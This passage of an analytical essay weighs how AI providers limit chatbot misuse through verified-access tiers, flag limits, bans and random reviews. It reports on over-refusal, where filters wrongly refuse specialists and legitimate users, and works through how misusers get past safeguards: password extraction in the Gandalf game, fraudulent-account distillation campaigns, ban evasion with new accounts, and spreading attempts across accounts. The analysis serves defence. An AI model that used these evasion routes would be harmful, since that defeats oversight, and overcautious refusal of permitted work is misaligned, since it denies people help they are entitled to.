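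| Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | None; the US government takes part in the review |

The evidence required for Red Team Access can separate real testing firms from misusers. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A real firm already has most of this, while a misuser would have to forge it or run a convincing testing firm for a year.

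Anthropic also requires members to let it keep their data for safety monitoring, with exceptions for some organisations. This requirement raises *q*, the chance of catching a misuser, but also raises *c* for legitimate users with confidential work.

Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. If each fraudulent application had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who applied weekly would have a 93% chance of being approved within a year. The results are unlikely to be independent, since reviewers can compare a new application with the old ones. But if a provider kept no record of earlier rejections, its verification would be much weaker than it looked.

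Legitimate users evidently want these tiers. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams. By early June, more than 200 companies and governments had access to Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying for it. Anthropic says reviews for Red Team Access now take more than two weeks because of high demand.

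These figures support the first condition, that legitimate users join, but not the second. A provider with 200 honest members would report the same number as one with 195 honest members and five misusers. Judging how well the sorting works would require knowing how many misusers applied, how many got in and how many the provider caught. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that its measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

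### A proposal to refuse by default

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) proposed a more general system nine months before OpenAI's pilot. The provider refuses ambiguous requests by default, but users can unlock particular subjects by verifying their identity or credentials. Experts divide each field into categories according to how often the knowledge serves harmless and harmful purposes. In the paper's biology example, anyone can get basic knowledge, gene-editing protocols require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate.

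The system classifies the model's answer and then checks whether the user has the credential for that category. If the user doesn't, the system can refuse and name the credential, or answer with extra logging when the classification is doubtful. Wybitul considers three ways to build such a system. Separate models for each set of permissions would be secure but impractical. Storing sensitive knowledge in modules that the provider can switch off is untested. An ordinary filter is the most practical, but it is less capable than the model it guards, and attackers can sometimes exploit this. Anthropic's split between Fable and Mythos resembles the filter option, with one model and two sets of safeguards.

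Wybitul makes separate arguments for requests that the provider now refuses and for those it now answers. For refused requests, verification seems to help some users without hurting any, because users who verify get an answer and the rest are no worse off. Wybitul adds that safety need not suffer if verification deters "the overwhelming majority of adversaries".

Suppose that, in the running example, 80% of the 495 flagged legitimate users verify and get their answers, a gain of 396 for the provider. Two verified misusers would cause a loss of 400, so the check has to keep out at least 94 of the 95 flagged misusers for the provider to gain overall. If misuse did a tenth as much harm, up to 19 misusers could get in and the provider would still gain. This supports Wybitul's idea of matching the check to the danger of each category, but it makes "strict improvement" too strong a claim for the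 most dangerous categories.

Wybitul acknowledges that verification places a new burden on legitimate users whose requests the provider currently answers. But it also hinders misusers who split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions that would each pass a filter. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85% of queries, and compares this with the roughly 0.5% that an existing filter wrongly refused.

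The comparison is out of date, because the newer filters that Cunningham and colleagues describe flag 0.05% of traffic, a seventeenth of the earlier 0.85%. Verification is a one-time task, though, whereas a refusal can recur. The average also doesn't show that the 0.85% would fall mainly on biologists, doctors and students, some of whom would meet the barrier every day until they verified.

### What a credential proves

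An identity check establishes who someone is, not what they intend to do. Suppose there are legitimate users and misusers, and 90% of each have a valid ID and are willing to show it. A flagged user then has a 16% chance of being a misuser whether or not they have shown an ID. Knowing the user's name helps only if it deters misusers from applying or helps the provider catch them later.

A professional certificate can by itself help identify legitimate users, because few misusers have one. If half of the 495 flagged legitimate users hold a biosafety certificate and only one of the 95 misusers does, the chance of misuse among certificate holders is 0.4%. This is just below the 0.5% threshold for the most harmful answers, so the provider should answer them. If two misusers have certificates, the chance is 0.8% and the provider should refuse. A certificate that excludes about 99% of misusers is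 therefore only just good enough for these answers.

People can also steal credentials or lend them. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in April 2026 that a group of outsiders had gained access to Mythos Preview, in part because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. A hardware key does little to prevent this kind of access, because the person who holds it may be the one letting others in.

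Limiting the number of users at an organisation reduces the risk that one of them will lend or lose their access. If each user has an independent 1% chance of doing so per year, an organisation with 75 users has a 53% chance of at least one lapse a year, and one with 25 users has a 22% chance. The 1% is only an illustration, but at similar rates, a large organisation that passes a careful review can be more likely to have a lapse than a careful individual who is not eligible to apply.

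A borrowed account also shifts the penalty to the member whose name is on it. The provider bans or reports that member, and the misuser may face no penalty. In the worked example, if a misuser can rent verified access for 50 and expects no penalty, the tier is still worth 200 to them and they will join. The provider can hold members responsible for what happens on their accounts, which gives them a reason to refuse to lend.

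Users without an institution may have good intentions but no way to prove them. Independent researchers can't apply for OpenAI's Red tier or Anthropic's two higher tiers. OpenAI requires applicants to its life-sciences programme to have a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission. Daybreak also isn't available in every region.

Organisations can fail verification for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the legal environment an applicant works in, the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. These factors may well predict misuse. But a menu can sort applicants only by things they can choose, and an honest applicant can't change most of these factors.

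Wybitul suggests that providers review such cases by hand until better credentials exist. OpenAI has also tried to reach people outside the programme. It lets approved security firms use the models on their customers' behalf without giving those customers access (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026), and it has committed $1 billion through *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services. A small hospital can benefit from both, but the arrangement with security firms does little for an independent researcher who wants to do the work personally.

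### Who pays for a stricter default

A freer tier for verified users makes a stricter default more attractive, because many of the legitimate users whom a strict filter would refuse can get an answer there instead. Suppose the provider can choose between the usual filter, which flags 95% of misusers and 5% of legitimate users, and a stricter one, which flags 99% and 15%. Suppose also that 80% of legitimate users can verify and will do so if flagged, and that no misuser gets into the tier.

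| Policy | Legitimate users who have to verify | Legitimate users refused | Misusers answered | Provider's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual filter, no tier | 0 | 495 | 5 | 8,405 |
| Stricter filter, no tier | 0 | 1,485 | 1 | 8,215 |
| Usual filter with tier | 396 | 99 | 5 | 8,801 |
| Stricter filter with tier | 1,188 | 297 | 1 | 9,403 |

The usual filter is better when there is no verified-access tier, but adding one makes the stricter filter better. Compared with the usual filter and no tier, the stricter filter with a tier reduces false refusals from 495 to 297, and four fewer misusers get an answer. The change looks good for nearly everyone, and it remains an improvement unless at least five of the misusers verify.

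The tier increases refusals for the 1,980 legitimate users who can't verify. The provider refuses 99 of them under the usual filter without a tier, and 297 under the stricter filter that comes with it. Refusals among the 7,920 who can verify fall from 396 to none, though 1,188 of them have to go through the check. Legitimate users without credentials are refused more often because the provider can't tell them from people it wants to keep out, much as careful drivers can't buy full cover because insurers can't tell them from careless ones.

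The sorting also makes legitimate users who remain unverified look more suspicious. With the usual filter, once 396 of the 495 flagged legitimate users have moved to the verified tier, 99 remain alongside the 95 misusers. The chance that an unverified flagged user is a misuser rises from 16% to 49%. Even partial answers become harder to justify. Before the sorting, a partial answer was worth giving if the harm a misuser could do with it was at most 5.2 times the benefit to a legitimate user. Afterward, that limit falls to about 1.04.

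Providers also have a commercial reason to be strict, since a more restricted default makes paid or specialised access more valuable. Axios notes that selective access lets companies earn money from their most capable models while restricting who can use them. So far, though, providers haven't simply tightened the default as they expanded the tiers. When Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos in September, it also loosened the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable and told users of its coding tool to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. A more accurate filter can make the default less restrictive for legitimate users without helping misusers, whether or not the provider offers tiered access.

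Both companies accept that their defaults block some legitimate work. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the safeguards on the first version of Fable were deliberately conservative. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would stop some agencies and businesses from fixing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The burden is greatest when the strict default takes effect before the tier opens, which raises the number of false refusals in the table from 297 to 1,485. Biologists faced a similar problem in 2026. Fable blocked professional questions about biology and drug development from its launch. While Anthropic was still enrolling the first participants in its life-sciences programme, other researchers in biology and chemistry had to use its Opus models, regardless of their credentials.

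## Strikes, session blocks and account bans

A provider that can't verify users in advance can still learn from what each account does later. If it judges every request separately, someone trying to misuse the chatbot can reword a refused request as often as they like. Keeping a record of flagged requests lets the provider end the session or close the account after too many. This limits the number of attempts and may deter people who have something to lose from trying at all.

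### Three flags in a session

Suppose each of the 10,000 users in the running example now has ten borderline requests to make in one session, and the filter's verdicts are independent. A misuser needs only one answer, which does the usual harm of 200, and stops after getting it. With ten tries, the retry formula gives a 40% chance of success.

Now let the provider end the session at the third flag. The misuser succeeds only if one of the first three requests gets through, so the chance drops to 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. A legitimate user reaches the limit only if the filter wrongly flags at least three of the ten requests. The chance of that is one minus the chances of zero, one and two flags:

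1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ − 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ ≈ 1.2%.

The next table compares different limits. The provider's loss is the harm done by misusers plus one point for each legitimate answer that a session block prevents.

| Session ends after | Misusers who get an answer | Legitimate users blocked | Legitimate answers lost | Provider's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flag | 5% | 40% | 18,572 | 19,572 |
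| 2 flags | 9.8% | 8.6% | 2,370 | 4,320 |
| 3 flags | 14.3% | 1.2% | 206 | 3,058 |
| 4 flags | 18.5% | 0.1% | 13 | 3,722 |
| No limit | 40.1% | 0% | 0 | 8,025 |

Three flags is the best limit with these numbers. The rule works because misusers collect flags 19 times as fast as legitimate users. But the count has to carry over between a user's sessions. Someone who can start a new session with a clean record gets three more tries each time, and after four sessions has a 46% chance of success, which is higher than in one session with no limit.

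Assuming that flags are independent understates how often the rule blocks specialists such as toxicologists. An earlier Anthropic filter wrongly flagged 26% of hard chemistry questions, and at that rate someone who asked ten of them would have a 50% chance of losing the session. Suppose a tenth of legitimate users are specialists who draw false flags at that rate, and the others draw them on 2.7% of requests, which keeps the average at 5%. The rule would then block 517 legitimate users (5.2%) instead of 114 (1.2%), and about 97% of the 517 would be specialists.

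The rule still benefits the provider overall, since it prevents about 5,170 points of harm while legitimate users lose about 1,070 answers. But a provider that knew only the average rate of false flags would expect less than a quarter of the blocks the rule causes. It could reduce these blocks by counting several flags on the same subject as one, although this would also give more tries to a misuser who keeps rewording a single request.

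### The password game

Pfister and colleagues tested session limits on data from a public game. In their threat model, a developer defends an application against attackers while trying not to hinder legitimate users, whose sessions are separate. The score that weighs these two aims is

*V* = (1 − λ)*Q* + λ*R*,

where *Q* is the share of attackers who fail, *R* is the share of legitimate sessions without a block, and λ is the weight on usability. In the running example, the three-flag limit has a *Q* of 86% and an *R* of 98.8%. With no limit, *Q* is 60% and *R* is 100%. If security and usability count equally, the scores are 0.92 and 0.80, and the limit wins unless λ is above about 0.96. (This score treats a blocked session as a total loss even if the user had only one question left, so it is harsher on session blocks than the table above.)

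In the game Gandalf, players try to get a chatbot to reveal a secret password. A player who enters the right password succeeds, so nobody has to judge whether a reply was harmful. In a trial in October and November 2024, the researchers randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a text summariser, or a chatbot restricted to one topic.

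Players began with an undefended level and a weakly defended one. They then met three stronger defences in random order: a check for certain words, a second model that reviewed the exchange, and longer instructions to the chatbot. The last level combined all three. The model and the application were also assigned at random, so the researchers could compare the defences without the results being skewed by better players choosing harder ones. They collected 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions from 15,448 players.

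Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached the last level beat it, depending on the application. But combining defences could also block many legitimate prompts. The researchers took the final prompts from many sessions, left out those that the weak defence stopped, and ran the rest through all three stronger defences. Blocking a prompt when any of the three flagged it stopped 87% of attacks but let through only 62% of a set of borderline legitimate prompts. Blocking a prompt only when all three flagged it let through 99% of the legitimate prompts but stopped only 15% of the attacks.

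Session limits could catch attackers without judging each prompt more strictly. The researchers selected successful sessions in which the winning prompt had got past every defence, then ran all the earlier prompts from those sessions through the defences and counted the flags. In 75% of these sessions, the combined defence flagged at least three earlier prompts, so a limit of three flags would have stopped the attack. The UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 that automated probing also drew many flags, which favours monitoring across requests.

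The 75% figure is probably too high for a real service. The researchers calculated it afterwards, so no player faced a session block or had a reason to avoid flags. Players also had no account to lose. Someone trying to misuse a real service who knew about the limit could make each attempt more carefully, or stop after two flags and start again. And a password is a single secret, which is much easier to define than the details that would make a chemistry answer dangerous.

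The legitimate sessions were also artificial. Pfister and colleagues assembled them from 1,000 ordinary prompts and 60 borderline ones, which they had written to set off the defences, and assumed that flags were independent. The combined defence wrongly flagged 2% to 11% of the ordinary prompts and 26% to 42% of the borderline ones, depending on the model. By the running example's arithmetic, a three-flag limit would end fewer than 9% of sessions with ten ordinary prompts, but between 51% and 86% of sessions with ten borderline ones. A provider whose filter made this many errors couldn't use a three-flag limit for specialists.

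### What a user has to lose

An account holder, unlike a Gandalf player, may have a subscription, saved conversations and a use for the chatbot tomorrow. The threat of a ban deters an attempt if

*g* < *qV*,

where *g* is what the user expects to gain from the attempt, *q* is the chance that the provider detects it and closes the account, and *V* is the value of keeping the account.

As before, ordinary service is worth 1 a round and the discount factor is 0.9, so a banned user loses 9. An attempt has a 5% chance of getting a forbidden answer and a 95% chance of a flag. If every flag leads to a ban, the expected loss is 0.95 × 9, or 8.55. That deters anyone who values the answer at less than 171, since 5% of 171 is 8.55. If only one flag in five leads to a ban, the threshold falls to about 34. A provider could also raise *q* by auditing some unflagged accounts at random.

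The condition changes if a banned user can open another account, because they then lose only the time and money needed to replace the old one, if that is less than *V*. If that loss is 1, the threat deters only people who value the answer at less than 19, even if every flag leads to a ban. Improving the service normally strengthens the threat by raising *V*, but not when users can restore everything with a minute's work.

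In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied online communities whose members could shed a bad reputation by changing their names. They found that much cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members. Members then have a reason to protect an established name, because anyone who gives it up is treated as a newcomer again.

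A chatbot provider could do the same by giving new accounts a stricter filter or lower usage limits. If these restrictions halve the value of the service for the first six rounds, a newcomer loses about 2.1. A ban then means a loss of 3.1 instead of 1, and the threat deters people who value the answer at up to about 59. But every honest newcomer also gets six rounds of poor service. Friedman and Resnick call this kind of loss an inherent social cost of letting people leave their reputations behind. A fee for each account would have a similar effect but would exclude people who can't pay it. An identity check makes it harder to return under another name.

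An organised group can get new accounts very easily. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns that the company attributes to three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training the developers' own models. One reseller of access ran over 20,000 accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned one, another took its place.

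These groups were copying a model, not seeking dangerous information, but someone seeking such information could use multiple accounts in the same way. In the running example, 14 tries give a 51% chance of success. If the user made two tries from each of seven accounts, no account would reach a third flag. The provider would have to notice that the accounts were linked, and Anthropic says it has built tools to detect such coordination.

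A single person can also get around a ban. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of a user who later carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated the account, but the user opened a second one and kept talking to ChatGPT. The company says it learned of the second account only after the shooting in February 2026. paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that the user somehow evaded the company's systems for stopping banned users from returning.

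This case shows a drawback of banning that the deterrence condition leaves out. When a banned user returns unrecognised, the provider has to start again without the record that made it suspicious of them. Restricting the old account and continuing to watch it might sometimes be safer than closing it. One case isn't enough to establish how often banned users return unrecognised, and it is unclear from these reports whether a better ban would have prevented the attack.

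### Penalties that hit the innocent

The deterrence calculation assumed that honest users never lose their accounts. That is impossible with a filter that sometimes flags them by mistake. The standard analysis of this problem comes from research on cartels. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that agree to keep output low and prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much its rivals produce, and the price falls both when a firm cheats and when demand is weak.

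The firms can sustain the agreement by cooperating as long as the price stays above a threshold. When the price falls below it, they all produce more for several periods and then return to the agreement. If the threat works, nobody cheats, so every price war follows weak demand and punishes firms that did nothing wrong. The firms still have to carry out the threat, because otherwise cheating would pay. But since price wars are costly and punish innocent firms, they should last no longer than needed to deter cheating.

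The same reasoning applies to suspensions. Suppose an honest user makes one borderline request a round and draws a false flag 5% of the time. With no penalties, the account is worth 10, counting the current round. Here is what it is worth if every flag brings a penalty, together with the largest gain from misuse that the penalty would deter:

| Penalty for each flag | Value of an honest user's account | Largest gain it deters |
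|---|---|---|
| Suspension for three rounds | 8.9 | 2.0 |
| Permanent ban | 6.9 | 5.6 |

If the users the provider hopes to deter value misuse at 1.5, a three-round suspension is enough to deter them. A permanent ban would work no better and would lower each honest user's payoff by another 2 points.

False bans hurt honest users and also reduce the ban's deterrent effect below the earlier figure of 8.55. An honest user already runs a 5% risk of a ban, so misuse raises the risk by only 90 percentage points. An account is also worth less to begin with if the provider may close it by mistake.

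The game theorist David Pearce, quoted in the economics blog post *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010), argues that it is generally better to punish seldom and severely, after outcomes that would be very unlikely if nobody had cheated. To deter equally well, a milder punishment has to follow a wider range of outcomes, which makes it harder to distinguish good behaviour from bad. This argument counts against a provider handing out mild penalties freely.

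Three flags in a row at the start of a chatbot session are stronger evidence of misuse than three flags spread across it. In the running example, about 86 misusers but only about one legitimate user start with three flags in a row, so a user with that record is almost certainly a misuser. Over whole sessions of ten requests, though, 114 of the 200 people whom the three-flag rule blocks are legitimate. Ending a session after any three flags is still reasonable because legitimate users lose little, but closing their accounts for good would be much harder to justify.

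Correlated flags weaken even the stronger evidence. If a tenth of legitimate users are specialists with the higher rate of false flags, about 18 legitimate users start with three flags in a row, and the chance that a user who starts this way is a misuser drops from 98.6% to 83%. That is more than enough to justify refusing the next request, but if all these users were banned, about one ban in six would be a mistake.

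Old flags should also expire. If one in 20 borderline requests is falsely flagged, an honest user collects three flags after an average of 60 such requests. A specialist with a false-flag rate of 26% collects three after about 12. A provider that banned people at their third flag, however old the first two were, would eventually ban most of its specialists.

### What providers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic both use graduated penalties, but neither publishes an exact number of strikes. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically warns the user or blocks the reply, and bans accounts for egregious behaviour "in a very limited set of circumstances". OpenAI's *Transparency and content moderation* lists the severity of a violation and any earlier violations among the factors that determine the penalty.

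OpenAI's help page on account warnings lists temporary suspensions as a step between warnings and permanent closures. Users can get a warning for trying to bypass safeguards, and they may lose their account if violations continue. According to the page, discussing a sensitive topic doesn't by itself mean a user will lose their account. This is useful for legitimate users to know, because they might otherwise avoid sensitive questions.

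Human reviewers deal with some of the weaknesses of counting flags. They can see that a toxicologist's 12 flags all come from the same line of work, which a count alone wouldn't show. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which focuses on violence, says that trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, including patterns of behaviour over time. If they find a serious enough violation, OpenAI may ban the user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

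Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that repeated violations can lead to a ban. For customers who build on its models, warnings depend on thresholds across the customer's entire account, which may carry requests from many people. If the threshold is a fixed number of suspect requests, a few people could trigger a warning for a large customer. A threshold based on the share of suspect requests would avoid this, but someone misusing the model could then go unnoticed in a large customer's traffic. Anthropic doesn't specify which kind it uses.

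It does publish totals for bans and appeals. The figures for 2026 come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and those for 2025 from Anthropic's previous report:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned on appeal | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3% | 11% |

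Bans rose almost eightfold, but misuse may not have risen as much. The totals include accounts banned for being in unsupported countries or for other breaches of the terms of service, and a single network of fraudulent accounts can add thousands of bans.

The appeals give some idea of how many bans were mistakes. Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans on appeal in 2026, about 0.4% of all bans in that period. That share is probably too low an estimate, because some innocent users surely gave up or opened a new account instead of appealing. If the people who didn't appeal had been innocent as often as those who did, about 1.2 million bans would have been mistakes. That is almost certainly too high, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal. The range is wide because only about 3.5% of bans led to an appeal in either period. Checking a random sample of bans would give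 a much better estimate.

### Whether warnings deter

The ban totals also don't show whether penalties change anyone's behaviour. Some evidence on warnings comes from *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024), which studied a project on the pornography site Pornhub in the United Kingdom. From February 2021, users who searched for terms associated with child sexual abuse material saw a warning that such material is illegal, along with details of an anonymous support service. In March 2022 the project added a simple chatbot that directed people to the same service.

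The site displayed about 4.4 million warnings during the project. In one year of detailed data, about 2.2 million sessions triggered at least one warning, and almost 82% of those triggered only one. In sessions with up to seven warnings, the share of searches that triggered one was slightly lower towards the end than at the start, but there was no such decline in sessions with eight or more. The researchers describe a group of 5,637 sessions, about 0.3% of those with a warning, in which users kept searching regardless.

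That resembles the pattern in chatbot logs, where most people make no second attempt and a few are very persistent. But the 82% alone can't show that the warning worked. Some users would have searched only once anyway, and others may have gone to another site. The data also count sessions rather than people, so someone who returned in a private browser window would look like a new user who stopped after one warning.

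Searches that triggered a warning fell from 0.101% of all searches in July 2021 to 0.080% in July 2022, after the chatbot was introduced. In July 2023, with the chatbot switched off for about a month, the share was 0.088%. These changes are consistent with the chatbot discouraging some searches beyond what the warning did alone. However, the site had changed the wording of the warning twice in the two months before the switch-off, and users may have learned over the years which words to avoid. There are no data from before the first warning, so the effect of the warning itself is unknown.

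The researchers found that people who came to Pornhub looking for illegal material usually stayed after a warning and watched other videos. A warning may be more effective when there is something lawful to do instead, but a refused chatbot user often has no close substitute for the answer they wanted. The Pornhub warning also referred to a serious crime, while a chatbot's warning usually concerns a company's usage policy.

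A provider could measure the effect of its warnings by sending them to a random half of the users who reach a certain number of flags. It would also have to count later flags on any other accounts it could link to the same people, since a user who responds to a warning by opening a new account would otherwise look like a success.

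## Consistent or randomized refusals

A provider that sends warnings to a random half of its users is running an experiment. It could also use randomness to make its policy harder for misusers to predict, as ticket inspectors and airport patrols do. Whether this works depends on what the provider randomizes. It could randomly choose which accounts its staff review, how strictly to treat each user, or whether to answer each request. Random reviews are a cheap way to deter misuse. Treating users differently at random is mainly useful for experiments, and answering at random is worse than a fixed policy once users can ask again.

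### Random reviews

An inspection game has an inspector who can't check everything and someone who may be tempted to break a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces such games to arms control in the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring. A chatbot provider is in the inspector's position when it has too few trained staff to read every account.

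Suppose a review takes staff time worth 1 and stops any misuse under way. Unreviewed misuse causes harm of 20, much less than the 200 in the running example, and gains the user 1. A user caught by a review gains nothing from the misuse and loses an account worth 9.

| | User complies | User misuses the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Provider reviews | Provider −1, user 0 | Provider −1, user −9 |
| Provider doesn't review | Both 0 | Provider −20, user +1 |

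In equilibrium, both sides choose at random, because constant review would deter all misuse and make the reviews a waste, while no review would lead every user to misuse the chatbot. When the provider reviews a share *r* of accounts, a user's expected payoff from misuse is (1 − *r*) − 9*r*, or 1 − 10*r*, which reaches zero at a review rate of 10%. The provider is willing to review some accounts and skip others only if the expected loss a review prevents equals the loss of 1 from conducting it. That happens when 5% of users misuse the chatbot, since 5% of 20 is 1. The provider then loses an average of 1 per account.

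The provider does far better by committing to a review rate in advance. If it reviews 11% of accounts, misuse has a negative expected payoff, so users comply and the provider loses only the 0.11 per account that it spends on reviews. This makes the provider a Stackelberg leader, a role that Avenhaus and colleagues find natural for inspectors. The provider has to make the rate known but keep secret which accounts it will review. If it always reviewed the same 11%, the other 89% could misuse the chatbot freely.

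Commitment also changes what a harsher penalty achieves. Without it, raising the penalty from 9 to 19 lowers the equilibrium review rate from 10% to 5%, but 5% of users still misuse the chatbot because that share depends only on the provider's payoffs. Christmann (2025), citing the political scientist George Tsebelis, states more generally that higher sanctions lead to less frequent enforcement when the enforcer is itself a player. A committed provider can use the harsher penalty to halve its reviews and still deter everyone in the example.

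*Computing the Optimal Strategy to Commit to* (Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm, 2006) gives a method for finding the best mixed strategy for a leader to commit to. For each response the follower might make, the method finds the leader's best mix of actions among those that make that response the follower's best choice. It then picks the best of these mixes. A computer can do this quickly when the follower's type is known, but the problem is hard in general when the follower could be one of many types.

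Milind Tambe's *Security and Game Theory* (2011) describes how such calculations came into use. Starting in 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport used software to choose random times and places for checkpoints and dog patrols, covering more valuable targets more often. Someone who watched for weeks could estimate the frequencies but couldn't predict the next day's schedule.

A provider can weight its reviews in the same way. With a gain of *g* and a penalty of *F*, the review rate has to reach *g*/(*g* + *F*). Suppose misuse is worth 4 on 1,000 accounts because of the tools they can access, and 1 on the other 9,000. With a penalty of 9, the rates are about 31% and 10%, or roughly 1,210 reviews in total. Reviewing everyone at the higher rate would take almost 3,080.

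A fixed number of reviews works less well if users can see when the provider has used them up. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector with a few inspections to spread over a longer period. Under its formula, with the numbers above and one review of an account in ten weeks, the provider should review in the first week with probability 1/19, raise the probability slowly to 1/11 by the ninth week, and use a leftover review in the tenth. A user who sees the review can safely misuse the chatbot afterwards, so this schedule still leaves the user an expected gain of 9/19, or about 0.47. If the user can't see whether a review has taken place, reviewing in one of the ten weeks picked at random reduces the expected gain to zero. A provider therefore shouldn't tell users that it has reviewed and cleared them, unless it keeps the chance of another review just as high.

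Von Stengel shows that the best inspection schedule doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded. This is convenient for a chatbot provider because an inspector can follow the schedule without knowing about violations that went unnoticed.

Random reviews have limits. If reviewers miss half of all misuse, the review rate has to double to 20%. If a banned user can replace the account with an effort worth 1, the rate has to be 50%. A misuser who values an answer at 100 would stay away only if the provider reviewed about 92% of accounts. For the most determined misusers, the provider therefore has to choose which accounts to review by their flags and use random reviews mainly to find what the filter missed.

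Honest users lose some privacy when staff read their conversations, but they still get their answers. Reviewers will also make mistakes. If they review 10% of honest users in each round and wrongly ban one in a hundred of those, each round will wrongly ban one in every thousand honest users.

### Random replies

If reviewing 10% of accounts is enough to deter users, a provider might similarly deter misuse by refusing only some flagged requests, chosen at random, so that misusers couldn't count on an answer.

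If the provider in the running example answers each flagged request with a probability of 10% and everyone asks once, its total drops from 8,405 to about 6,555. The payoff of a random mix is the weighted average of the payoffs of its policies, here 90% of 8,405 plus 10% of −10,100, the result of answering everyone. A mix can beat both policies only if it changes what users do. Random reviews do this because a misuser picked for review loses 9, whereas a refused user loses nothing and can try again.

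If the chatbot makes a new random choice on each try and retrying carries no penalty, refusing 90% of the time gives a user a 65% chance of getting an answer within ten tries. In the running example, about 62 of the 95 flagged misusers would get an answer, and the provider's total would fall to about −3,650. To keep a misuser's chance of getting an answer within ten tries to 10%, the provider would have to refuse about 99% of the time, which is hardly different from always refusing.

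Random refusals also treat users arbitrarily. Two nurses can ask the same question on the same day and get different replies for no reason either could discover. The one who was refused learns that asking again often works. If legitimate users habitually retry after every refusal, the provider can no longer use retries to distinguish them from misusers.

### One draw per user

The provider could fix this by making the random draw once and keeping the result. A user who was refused would then be refused on every equivalent request, so asking again would not help, and a misuser's chance of success would stay at 10%.

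To give equivalent requests the same randomised outcome, the provider has to recognise them. Suppose each draw has a 10% chance of producing an answer, and the provider recognises 80% of rewordings and treats the other 20% as new requests with new draws. A user who asks once and rewords the request nine times then has a 25% chance of getting an answer. If the provider recognises 95% of rewordings, the chance is 14%. These figures assume that users reword blindly, whereas a misuser will look for wordings that the provider fails to connect. If the provider groups requests too broadly, one unlucky draw can shut a legitimate user out of a whole subject. Each new account also gets a new draw, so someone with seven accounts has a 52% chance even if the provider recognises every rewording within each account.

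Current systems can treat equivalent requests very differently. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the same forty digits in two formats. The model refused none of the requests when the digits were written without spaces, but it refused 44% when the digits were separated by spaces. The digits were harmless, so these were false refusals that depended on formatting.

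Wording matters less in ordinary requests but still has a noticeable effect. In *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, Gondil (2026) gave four models 300 requests on sensitive subjects, each in three wordings. Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 gave the same verdict on all three wordings for 87% to 89% of requests, compared with 75% for GPT-5.2. Gondil also reports that almost no request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%, and takes this as a sign that models are rarely undecided. But with three wordings, the possible refusal rates are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, so that range would be nearly empty whatever the model did.

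A model can refuse rarely and still refuse inconsistently. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, wrote five variations of each of 2,000 prompts, then compared every prompt a model refused with the most similar ones it accepted. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B, each refused about 4.7% of the prompts. By their measure, 41% of Mistral's refusals seriously contradicted its treatment of similar prompts, compared with 0.4% of Qwen's. The gap is probably exaggerated, because the measure uses each model's own internal representation of words, and the scale of these representations can differ between models. The test for similarity was also fairly loose, so some of the contradictions may be reasonable distinctions between different questions.

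Even perfect recognition wouldn't justify the draw. It would only return the provider's total to 6,555, the figure for a single try, and refusing every flagged request would still earn more. Luck alone would decide which tenth of legitimate users got answers.

A better reason to treat users differently at random is to find out which policy works better. The provider could assign half of its users to partial answers and half to refusals, keep each user in the same group, and compare how many leave. If 10% of one group and 12% of the other would leave, the provider would need about 3,800 users per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It could then give everyone the better policy. The unequal treatment lasts only as long as the experiment, and the provider can limit it to choices it is undecided about.

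### Mixing replies under a risk limit

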